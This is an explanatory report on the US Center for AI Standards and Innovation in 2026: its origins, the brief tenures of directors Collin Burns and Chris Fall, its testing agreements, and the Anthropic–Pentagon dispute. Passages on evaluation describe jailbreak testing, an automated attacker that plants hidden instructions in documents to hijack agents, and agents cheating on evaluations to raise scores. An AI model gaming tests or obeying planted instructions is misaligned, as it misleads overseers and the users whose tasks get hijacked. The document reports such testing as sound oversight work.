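# The resignation of CAISI director Chris Fall in July 2026

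## What is CAISI, and who led it before April 2026?

Chris Fall resigned as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 20 July 2026, about three months after taking the job. CAISI is the US government office that tests advanced AI models. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure the same day without giving a reason, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) and Quartz (2026).

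CAISI is a small office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST works on measurement and technical standards. NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes the institute as a non-regulatory agency, so it can publish a guideline but cannot license a product or fine a company for ignoring the guideline. CAISI applies this kind of work to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, often before their public release. Such early testing is called pre-deployment evaluation. By mid-2026, CAISI was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, Quartz reported.

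### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced CAISI in November 2023 under the name US AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop. Britain set up its own institute the same month, now called the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Commerce Department created the American institute at President Biden's direction, to support duties he had already given the department, according to its *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Congress did not write the institute's tasks into law.

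In its first year the institute hired a leadership team and reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The National Security Agency (NSA) took part through the Defense Department, and ten national laboratories took part through the Energy Department.

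The institute's future was uncertain for some months after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that kept "safety" in the name and left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The new name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June did not include "safety".

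Lutnick presented the renaming as a break with the old institute. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." This is an odd description of the old institute, which had no power to regulate. It could only publish guidance and test models whose makers had agreed to the testing. Lutnick may have meant that companies can come to be expected to follow voluntary standards, but the statement gives no example.

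In the same statement, CAISI's tasks changed much less than the rhetoric. It would stay inside NIST and continue to make voluntary agreements with AI developers, test models for dangerous capabilities, write guidelines and work with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. In a change of emphasis, Lutnick's department made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for AI testing and told it to look for backdoors (hidden functions that let an outsider in) and foreign influence in rival countries' models. CAISI was also to argue abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

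People close to the subject disagreed about how much all this amounted to. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," in a statement published by MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, seemed to want something narrower. In July 2025 Kratsios described an agency that would first produce standards, after which industry could "do all the evals that they ever imagined," as FedScoop reported. (Evals are evaluations, the tests themselves.)

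Carson's reading has proved more accurate on testing. The administration's own AI Action Plan, published the day before Kratsios spoke, called for the government to build and maintain national security evaluations of AI, and CAISI kept running them. Some staff also stayed. In April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, head of AI safety, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano still held that title in mid-2026, when Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counted the office's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

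The stated purpose of the work did change. In a March 2026 briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) gave CAISI five areas of focus: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The fourth is familiar from the 2023 announcements. The formal task list has changed less. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats it almost word for word after the center's second renaming in autumn 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI".

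### How an evaluation works

CAISI gets access to American companies' models for evaluation through voluntary agreements, usually memoranda of understanding. Under the memoranda that NIST described in March 2026, CAISI gets privileged access to a model both before and after release. The company also waives its terms of service, which bar ordinary customers from trying to jailbreak a model (prompt it to bypass its safeguards) and let the company cut off those who do. CAISI's testers have to make such attempts repeatedly to learn much about whether the safeguards hold.

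CAISI needs no such agreement to evaluate open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Much of its work on Chinese systems involves these models. It has published assessments of models from DeepSeek and, in 2026, of GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. The Action Plan also asked for checks on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and one of CAISI's DeepSeek publications covers this.

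Once the testers have the model, they run automated tests of its general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They also run national security tests, which check whether the model could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. Johnson, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, adds nuclear weapons to the list. The June 2025 wording permits this because it names its three risks only as examples. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations. It draws on the TRAINS agencies for specialist knowledge, and their number had grown to more than ten by May 2026.

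CAISI also tests agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf by reading email, opening files or running programs. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in a document, which the agent then obeys as though the user had written it. To study hijacking, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then built an automated attacker that tries an attack, keeps the versions that work best, varies them and tries again. CAISI measures how much of this effort it takes to break each model. It uses this method because, according to NIST, fixed security tests often make models look more secure than they are, since a real attacker adapts.

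Agents can also cheat on evaluations to get a higher score, a problem CAISI has published research on. A good result therefore needs some checking before anyone relies on it.

CAISI shares its findings with the company in confidence so that the company can fix weaknesses in its safeguards before others find them. It also passes findings to national security agencies. A public report may or may not follow. For American models, the public has often had to rely on what the developer chose to disclose.

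In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and found security problems. Both companies then made improvements and described them publicly, according to NIST (2025).

CAISI also uses the results in its other main task, helping to write standards. In early 2026 it was seeking comments on a draft guideline for running automated evaluations so that others can reproduce them. It was also preparing guidance on agent security and on preventing distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Its partners in this work include the research organizations METR, RAND and SecureBio, along with more than 290 members of a NIST consortium. They can offer CAISI resources that a memorandum with an AI lab may not, such as private tests that no developer could have trained on.

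### Why nobody has to act on the results

OpenAI and Anthropic fixed the problems of 2025 voluntarily, and CAISI could have done very little if they had refused. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in mid-2026 that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

CAISI depends on companies to volunteer their models for testing, and a company that does so has not promised to delay a release if the test goes badly. CAISI has no rule to enforce against the company, and its parent agency is not a regulator. A company could also stop taking part if CAISI pushed too hard, which gives the office a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests.

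CAISI does not have much more power over the rest of the government. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, but that role does not let it give orders to the NSA or the Department of Energy. Even within the Commerce Department, other offices hold the binding powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls, the rules on who may receive a technology, and it can choose whether to take CAISI's findings into account.

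This arrangement has some advantages. Companies may show more to an office that cannot punish them, and testers who do not decide on releases have less reason to bias their results. The drawback is that CAISI's influence depends on whether powerful people want its advice. And because the department sets the office's duties, a secretary can rename it or rewrite its mission with a press release, as Lutnick did.

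### The director's job and who has held it

Because the office has so little formal power, it depends heavily on its director. Raimondo chose the first one in February 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists the director's duties as executive leadership, management and oversight of the institute, and coordination with NIST, the Commerce Department and other agencies. The chief technology officer, then Elham Tabassi of NIST, ran the key technical programs. The director therefore manages the office and takes its findings to the people who can use them, but does not decide whether a company may release a model. The director answers to the head of NIST and, above that, to the commerce secretary.

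The Commerce Department appoints CAISI's director without Senate confirmation. Raimondo personally named the first director, and in April 2026 the department chose first Collin Burns and then Fall, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By contrast, the president nominates the director of NIST, the agency above CAISI, and the Senate votes on the nomination. A CAISI director can therefore start within days of the department's decision and can lose the job just as quickly.

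Before April 2026, only one person had publicly held the title of director. Elizabeth Kelly, until then an economic policy adviser to President Biden, became director on 7 February 2024. She oversaw the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and the institute's dealings with its counterparts abroad. Johnson dates the testing work with those two companies to early in the Trump administration, but the agreements came first. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump's inauguration, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported from her LinkedIn post.

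The Commerce Department seems to have announced no successor, permanent or acting, for about the next fourteen months. Lutnick's statement on the renaming did not name a director. CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its work when NIST briefed its advisers in March 2026. Somebody may have been acting head without any public notice, but Kane's title does not show that it was Kane. NIST also had an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, who took that role in January 2025. Axios (2025) noted the following month that Trump had yet to nominate anyone for the permanent post.

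Some reports from July 2026 wrongly state that David Sacks led CAISI before Burns and Fall. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), in Ukrainian, and *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* (张), in Chinese, both make this error. Both headlines also call Fall Trump's new "AI czar", which suggests that the error came from confusing two jobs. The AI czar is the White House official who coordinates AI policy, while the CAISI director runs a testing office several levels down in the Commerce Department.

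Trump chose David Sacks, a venture capitalist, as White House AI and crypto czar in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*), while Kelly was still running the institute. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* distinguishes that post from the CAISI directorship and says Sacks left it in March 2026. Sacks had considerable influence over AI policy, and so probably over CAISI's prospects, but was never its director.

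## Why did Collin Burns leave within a week?

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had come from Anthropic, to direct CAISI, a job nobody had publicly held since Elizabeth Kelly left. Burns reportedly started on Monday 20 April. By Thursday he was out, and the department had picked Chris Fall. The most likely reason is that people in the White House objected to his time at Anthropic, a company the administration was fighting in court. That explanation relies on anonymous sources, though, and according to the department, Burns had not yet finished joining.

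### Burns's research

Early in his career, Burns worked with Hendrycks and other colleagues to create MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020). For several years, AI companies quoted their models' MMLU scores as a standard measure of general knowledge.

His next well-known paper, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), dealt with models that give false answers. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of what a model "knows" in its internal activity instead of its replies. They took a yes-or-no question, attached "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed each. Then they trained a small program to turn those numbers into a probability that each version was true. Instead of giving the program the right answers, they trained it to make the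 two probabilities add up to one and to keep both away from one half. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompts pushed a model toward wrong answers. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of the method, which is that features of a text other than its truth can meet the same two conditions.

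At OpenAI, Burns led *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of how people might supervise a model more capable than they are. Companies train models partly on human judgments of their answers, and those judgments become unreliable once the model is more capable than the judge. The study used a small model as a stand-in for the human. This model, at about the level of GPT-2, labeled a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. When they adjusted the training to let GPT-4 keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the small model. Results were much poorer on predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, a task closer to the way companies train their products. Ordinary training on the small model's labels closed only about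 a tenth of the performance gap between the small model and GPT-4 trained on good labels.

Burns had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Researchers had reason to respect the choice. CAISI's staff design tests and worry about models that game them, and Burns had worked on both measurement and deception. He had also worked at two of the companies CAISI tests. But the director's job, as the department first described it, was mostly management and coordination with other agencies. Fall, a former Energy Department official, had far more experience with such work than Burns, who came from research.

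### Two accounts of four days

Nobody has published much about what happened on the Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday 23 April the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that the department had "tapped" Burns and then changed its mind. The Washington Post reported that the change had come from the White House.

The Post relied on unnamed sources, and other outlets have summarized its story in slightly different ways. MeriTalk wrote that Burns had the job and was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Nimitz Tech's newsletter *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) also describes a forced resignation after four days, but attributes it to both concern about his ties to Anthropic and a lack of internal vetting.

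These accounts are consistent if the Commerce Department hired Burns without properly clearing the choice with the White House. The department very likely knew who his last employer was, since anyone could find it on LinkedIn, but officials elsewhere may well have learned of the appointment late and objected then. This sequence is a guess, but it would explain why Burns was appointed on Monday and an objection to his public résumé emerged by Thursday.

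Mitchell wrote in the Daily Signal that the Commerce Department selected Fall while Burns was "in the onboarding process." A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. A department spokesman praised Fall's "scientific leadership." Neither criticized Burns or explained what had changed since the department chose him.

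The Daily Signal corrected Mitchell's story, which had originally reported that Burns would leave CAISI. The corrected version treats him as a candidate whom the department replaced before he took over. The Daily Signal did not explain the correction, which may have followed a request from the department, better information from a source, or both. When Fall resigned in July, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) repeated the onboarding account.

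In both accounts, the department chose Burns and then reversed itself within days. They differ on whether he was ever director, who made the decision and whether Anthropic was involved. The first difference may be smaller than it looks, because new employees often spend their first week on forms, briefings and computer accounts. Burns could have started work on Monday and still been "onboarding" when somebody asked him to resign. The usual view outside the department is that he held the post. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* counts Fall as the second CAISI director to resign within three months.

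The department's account of why Burns left is weaker than the Post's because only the Post's explains the timing. An agency does not normally recruit a specialist and drop him in the same week over a general preference for somebody else. The officials Mitchell quoted gave no more specific reason, and they did not deny that Anthropic was the problem. The department had an interest in presenting the reversal as its own decision, though the Post's sources may also have had an interest in embarrassing the White House.

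Federal ethics rules were also an ordinary reason to hesitate over someone from Anthropic. They generally bar a new official from specific matters involving a recent employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. Burns might have had to stay out of CAISI's work on Anthropic's models, which would have been a serious handicap in April 2026. However, the department could have foreseen this when it chose him, and none of the reports gives it as the reason he left.

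### The quarrel with Anthropic

The dispute began in contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon over how the military could use the company's models in classified work. Anthropic wanted assurance that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, as Boak and O'Brien (2026) explained in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be allowed to use them in any way it considered lawful.

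The difference matters because a promise to stay within the law would have ruled out very little. As Platformer pointed out, no statute covers autonomous weapons and no regulation sets standards for AI-assisted surveillance. Hegseth's argument also has some force, because a military that depends on a supplier's model has reason to worry if the supplier can decide which lawful operations the model may support.

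On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow unrestricted use or lose the Pentagon's business, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk, a label usually kept for foreign adversaries and never before given to an American company. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and wrote that his administration "will not do business with them again!" OpenAI soon signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that by the end of April Google had accepted the same "any lawful" terms as OpenAI and xAI, which left Anthropic as the exception among the big developers.

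Some people on the administration's side thought Hegseth had gone too far. Dean Ball had helped write the AI Action Plan in the White House and was working for OpenAI by July, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reported that Ball called the treatment of Anthropic a "death rattle of the old republic."

Anthropic challenged the label in two federal courts. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked enforcement of Trump's order to the agencies, and a ruling in the company's favor also suspended the label. The government appealed within about a week. It added the heads of several agencies with no obvious part in the dispute, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* described this as a significant escalation. According to The New Guard's *Anthropic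 Built a Weapon*, in the second week of April an appeals court declined to block the label. This was presumably in the company's other case.

Burns was joining a government that was still in court against the company he had just left. Neither the label nor Trump's order barred the company's former employees from public office, but both made his appointment politically awkward for anyone in the White House who had to defend it to Hegseth, or to a president who had sworn off the company two months earlier.

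### The alarm over Mythos

By the time Burns reportedly started work, however, part of the administration was trying to make peace with Anthropic because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced on 7 April and declined to release to the public. Anthropic described the model as better than human experts at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and some of these flaws had gone unnoticed for decades.

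Anthropic at first gave about 40 organizations access to the model. Companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were to use it through a program called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic also briefed the government. Bloomberg's editors, who worried about the harm from the White House's feud with the company, thought this was largely what the public should want from a developer in that position.

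Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. David Sacks, the former AI czar and a frequent critic of Anthropic, had accused the company of scaring people before, but Boak and O'Brien reported that this time he thought the danger was "more on the real side." He reasoned that a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, and that several bugs together can make an attack. UK AISI tested Mythos and called it a step up from earlier models, but its finding that Mythos could break into systems applied only to those with weak security.

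Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, argued that Mythos was not special. He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to release open-weight models with the same abilities in a year to eighteen months. If he was right, the government would need to know what each new model could do, which is CAISI's job, because keeping one company at a distance would not solve the problem.

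Bessent was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, who did not usually deal with AI policy, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). She arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Friday 17 April. Before the meeting, an official told Boak and O'Brien that any new technology the government might use would need a period of technical evaluation. The Miami Herald reported that relations appeared to improve after the meeting.

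Burns's first day was reportedly the following Monday. The day before, news broke that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a briefing in The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*. The NSA's parent, the Defense Department, was trying to keep Anthropic out of government contracts. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that NSA staff were using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products, and described the mood in the administration as something like "a mild panic."

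This timing complicates the idea that the administration dropped Burns simply because it was hostile to Anthropic. The chief of staff had just met the company's chief executive, and a Pentagon agency was using Anthropic's best model. Hostility persisted, but more in some offices than in others. No report has identified which official objected to Burns. It could have been someone who agreed with Hegseth, or someone who was happy to talk to Amodei but did not want a former Anthropic employee in charge of testing the company's models during negotiations.

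The administration's treatment of Anthropic was just as contradictory the week after Burns left. Transformer reported that the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies, partly because it feared misuse and partly because it doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint. Officials were also drafting guidance that would let federal agencies use the model despite the supply chain label. Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

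Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios that such contradictions arise when one agency makes policy through a contract. Other agencies do not want to accept the results of the Pentagon's failed negotiation, so they look for exceptions. Ball was more worried about the White House's request to limit access, which had no legal basis, and called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." The government was making such decisions about Mythos the same week that CAISI changed directors.

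### Reactions to the removal

Commerce officials were polite about Burns and said little else. Nimitz Tech treated the episode partly as an example of how hard it is for the government to recruit technical people. Burns's experience can only have made this harder. Many of the people best qualified to run CAISI work at the companies it tests, and they would have to leave those jobs to take the post. After April they had to consider that they could lose the new job within days because of a past employer.

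The removal was still causing trouble for the department in August, when Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that the department had failed to give CAISI stable leadership. Khanna called Burns a "respected AI researcher" whom the department had ousted after four days, and added that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. The letter shows how widely people in Washington accepted the Post's explanation. But it is not independent evidence for that explanation, since Khanna attributed the belief to others and did not claim to know who had made the decision.

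Burns does not seem to have given his own account in public. He could settle at least one disputed point, whether anyone asked him to resign from a job he had already started.

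## Who is Chris Fall, and what did CAISI do under him?

Chris Fall trained as a neuroscientist and has spent most of his later career managing research for the US government. Before the Commerce Department picked him to replace Collin Burns, he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science, which is responsible for ten national laboratories. He had no comparable record in AI. Early in his three months as director, CAISI announced testing agreements with three more AI companies, though much of the work on them probably happened before he arrived.

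### A career in research management

Fall studied mechanical engineering and earned a doctorate in neuroscience at the University of Virginia, and later earned an MBA from Northwestern University. According to the Energy Department biography attached to his *The Big Questions* (2019), he held research fellowships at the University of California at Davis and New York University, then taught at the University of Illinois at Chicago. *Chris Fall, Ph.D*, a profile from the university consortium ORAU, lists his field as basic neurobiology and bioengineering and credits him with 24 peer-reviewed papers.

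Fall entered government through the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the Navy. He ran its international liaison office from 2012 to 2013 and was deputy director of research until 2014, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). The Navy then lent him to the White House science office for three years (2014 to 2017, according to a newsletter hosted by PPPL, a fusion laboratory in Princeton). He handled defense programs there and later led the division for national security and international affairs, under both Obama and Trump. He then returned to the Office of Naval Research as acting chief scientist.

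In January 2018 Fall became principal deputy director of ARPA-E, an Energy Department agency that tries to turn new research into commercial products. The agency had no director, so he ran it. That May, Trump announced he would nominate Fall to lead the Office of Science, which had lacked a permanent director since January 2017. Daley's *Chris Fall Picked to Lead the Department of Energy's Office of Science* put the office's budget at $6 billion. The Senate confirmed Fall, and he held the post during the second half of Trump's first term.

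The Office of Science funds more basic research in the physical sciences than any other American body, and it builds and operates large facilities that outside researchers can use. Its director mostly manages other people's science. In 2019, for example, Fall presented the office's first awards to distinguished scientists at the laboratories. Program staff chose five winners from the laboratories' nominees, and each received $1 million over three years. Fall had some contact with AI in this job, as a funder. MITRE (2021) credited him with a "key part" in the Energy Department's investments in AI, quantum science and synthetic biology, although this was in a press release welcoming him as a new executive.

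MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. In December 2021 it made Fall vice president for applied sciences, in charge of 1,100 engineers, scientists and other staff. Bennet says he stayed for three years; MeriTalk, based on his LinkedIn profile, says nearly four. ORAU lists him as a consultant after that.

Bennet also reports that Fall was a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce just before taking over CAISI. If so, the department already knew him, which would help explain how it replaced Burns within days. MeriTalk names MITRE as his most recent employer and does not mention the advisory post. Bennet's article is not wholly reliable on dates, since it places CAISI's June 2025 renaming shortly before Fall's arrival in April 2026.

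### How he compared with Burns

Burns had built language models and studied how to test and supervise them, and Fall had little experience with that work. Fall had run laboratories and research budgets and had worked inside the agencies that CAISI needs as partners, which Burns had done little of.

Fall's résumé suited the managerial side of the job better. CAISI borrows specialists from the Defense and Energy departments, and Fall had spent years in both. He had also run a much larger office. CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer, or roughly one four-hundredth of the Office of Science's budget when Trump nominated him to lead it.

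Fall lacked practice in judging AI evaluations. A model can do badly on a hacking test because it cannot hack, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it refused to try. Someone has to work out the reason before the result goes to the White House. Fall had to rely on his staff for much of this work, which Burns could have done himself. CAISI's staff were good, and such reliance is normal for the head of a science agency, who cannot be an expert in everything it studies.

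Fall was also the safer choice politically. His published biographies list no job at any of the companies CAISI tests, and he had already served under Trump. His years in Obama's White House do not seem to have counted against him.

A Commerce Department spokesman told Mitchell in April that Fall had "been selected to serve as the next Director" of CAISI. NIST confirmed his role to MeriTalk about a week later and called him "CAISI Director Chris Fall" in its announcement of 5 May. None of these statements described the appointment as temporary, acting or interim.

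In July, after Fall had resigned, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary." The official may have been describing a private understanding, since Fall took over at very short notice and could reasonably have agreed to stay only until the department found somebody else. But the public evidence from April and May indicates that Fall was director, not "Acting CAISI Director," the title the department gave Arvind Raman in July.

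### The testing agreements of 5 May 2026

Twelve days after the department named Fall, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* announced voluntary agreements with those three companies. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024. NIST said it had renegotiated these to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson confirmed that both were still in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government was therefore testing Anthropic's models by agreement while fighting the company in court.

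The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its public release. Testing before release gives the company a chance to fix a problem before anyone can exploit it. Later testing is useful because users find new ways to get dangerous help from a model and companies keep changing their products. NIST did not say which models the agreements cover or how far ahead of release a company should hand one over. If a company supplies a model a few days before launch, CAISI can run its automated tests but has little time to investigate a strange result.

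NIST added that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model will usually refuse to help someone make a pathogen. Testers learn from the refusal that the safeguard worked that time, but not how much the model could help someone who got past it. Without safeguards, testers can measure that ability directly, then test the normal version to see how hard it is to get past the safeguards. "Frequently" implies that companies do not always provide such a version, and NIST did not suggest that they must.

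The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, a tester has to know the right answer, and in some fields the government keeps that answer secret. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations, so the national security agencies presumably lead much of the classified work, but NIST did not explain how they divide it.

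Microsoft said in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it would work with CAISI, under their agreement, to test its frontier models and assess their safeguards. The two would also develop shared datasets and testing procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI at the same time.

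Companies chose whether to sign the agreements, and NIST described any changes they might make after a test as "voluntary product improvements." NIST also said that the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. Flexibility is sensible when a test can become obsolete within months, but loose terms also make it harder to say that a company has broken them.

Axios called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. That may have been true for the White House, since news reports the day before had said the administration was considering more oversight of AI, including clearance of new models before release. The change was smaller for CAISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from 2024, had already promised access to major new models before and after release.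 The 2024 summary describes research into "safety risks" and ways to reduce them, while the 2026 announcement emphasizes national security and competition with other countries more. The 2024 summary does not mention classified testing or reduced safeguards, though CAISI may have had both in practice.

The biggest change was that CAISI could now expect early access to models from five of the leading American developers instead of two.

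### The missing web page

The announcement did not stay up for long. On 11 May, a Reuters reporter found that the link led to an error message (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The link later redirected to CAISI's general site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered Reuters' questions about it.

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself over who gets to regulate AI* reported that CAISI staff were told to take the page down but were not given a reason. It discussed the deletion in the context of a fight over who should test frontier models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the work in a civilian office that companies would trust. National security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it, and some of Trump's aides opposed new regulation altogether. The security officials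 or the aides could plausibly have wanted the press release removed because it presented CAISI as the government's main tester, but nobody has publicly identified who gave the order.

NIST does not seem to have restored the page. In early December 2026, its list of news about the center still omitted the announcement, although it included items from 2024 and from later in 2026. NIST could have restored the page elsewhere on its site without listing it there. The text survives because someone saved a copy on the day NIST released it.

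Deleting the page did not cancel the agreements. In July, Quartz still counted Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies working with CAISI, and Transformer's sources said model testing was continuing as before. But the deletion made the arrangement harder for the public to follow, because NIST's announcement was the government's fullest description of it.

### What Fall did and what his staff did

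Fall's name is attached to the May agreements mainly through a quotation, in which he said that independent measurement was "essential to understanding frontier AI" and that the agreements would help CAISI expand its work. He may have settled the last details, but CAISI is unlikely to have negotiated three new agreements and revised two old ones in the twelve days after his selection. In March, before either Burns or Fall arrived, NIST had already described to its outside advisers the access CAISI gets under its memoranda.

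The same caution applies to the more than 40 completed evaluations that NIST cited in the May announcement. That total covers all the evaluations CAISI had done under such agreements up to then, including some of unreleased models. Nearly all of this work must predate Fall, which shows that CAISI had kept testing during the long period when it had no publicly named director.

CAISI's staff also kept publishing through the change of director. They evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April, the month Fall was chosen, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI made two smaller agreements at around the time of the DeepSeek evaluation, judging by their place in NIST's news list. One was with the General Services Administration, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies might buy, and the other was a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit. Fall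 has no documented part in any of this work. By late June, there were reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, as Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) noted.

Paul Christiano was the best-known member of the technical staff to stay through Fall's tenure. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security. Fall did not have this expertise. When the OpenAI Foundation announced in September that Christiano was joining its board, it called him a senior tech adviser at CAISI, not head of AI safety, so his title may have changed by then.

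Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes his CAISI role in the past tense. Serving on OpenAI's board while testing its models for the government would be hard, but the two descriptions leave it unclear whether he had already left CAISI.

Less is known about the other leaders. In April 2024, Raimondo also named Adam Russell as chief vision officer and Mara Campbell as acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, according to NIST. By March 2026, Andrew Kane was chief of staff, so at least some of the management had changed before Fall arrived.

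In June, Fall was reportedly briefed on the abilities of Anthropic's newest models and held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. This is the clearest record of what he did personally.

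## How much say did CAISI have over restrictions on AI models in mid-2026?

CAISI had little say over whether the government restricted a model that summer, and perhaps somewhat more over when a restriction ended. Its staff tested Anthropic's Fable 5, which the government forced off the market on 12 June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose wide release the government delayed later that month. But people in the White House, the Treasury and other parts of the Commerce Department made the decisions, and President Trump's new testing rules gave the leading roles to other agencies.

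### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

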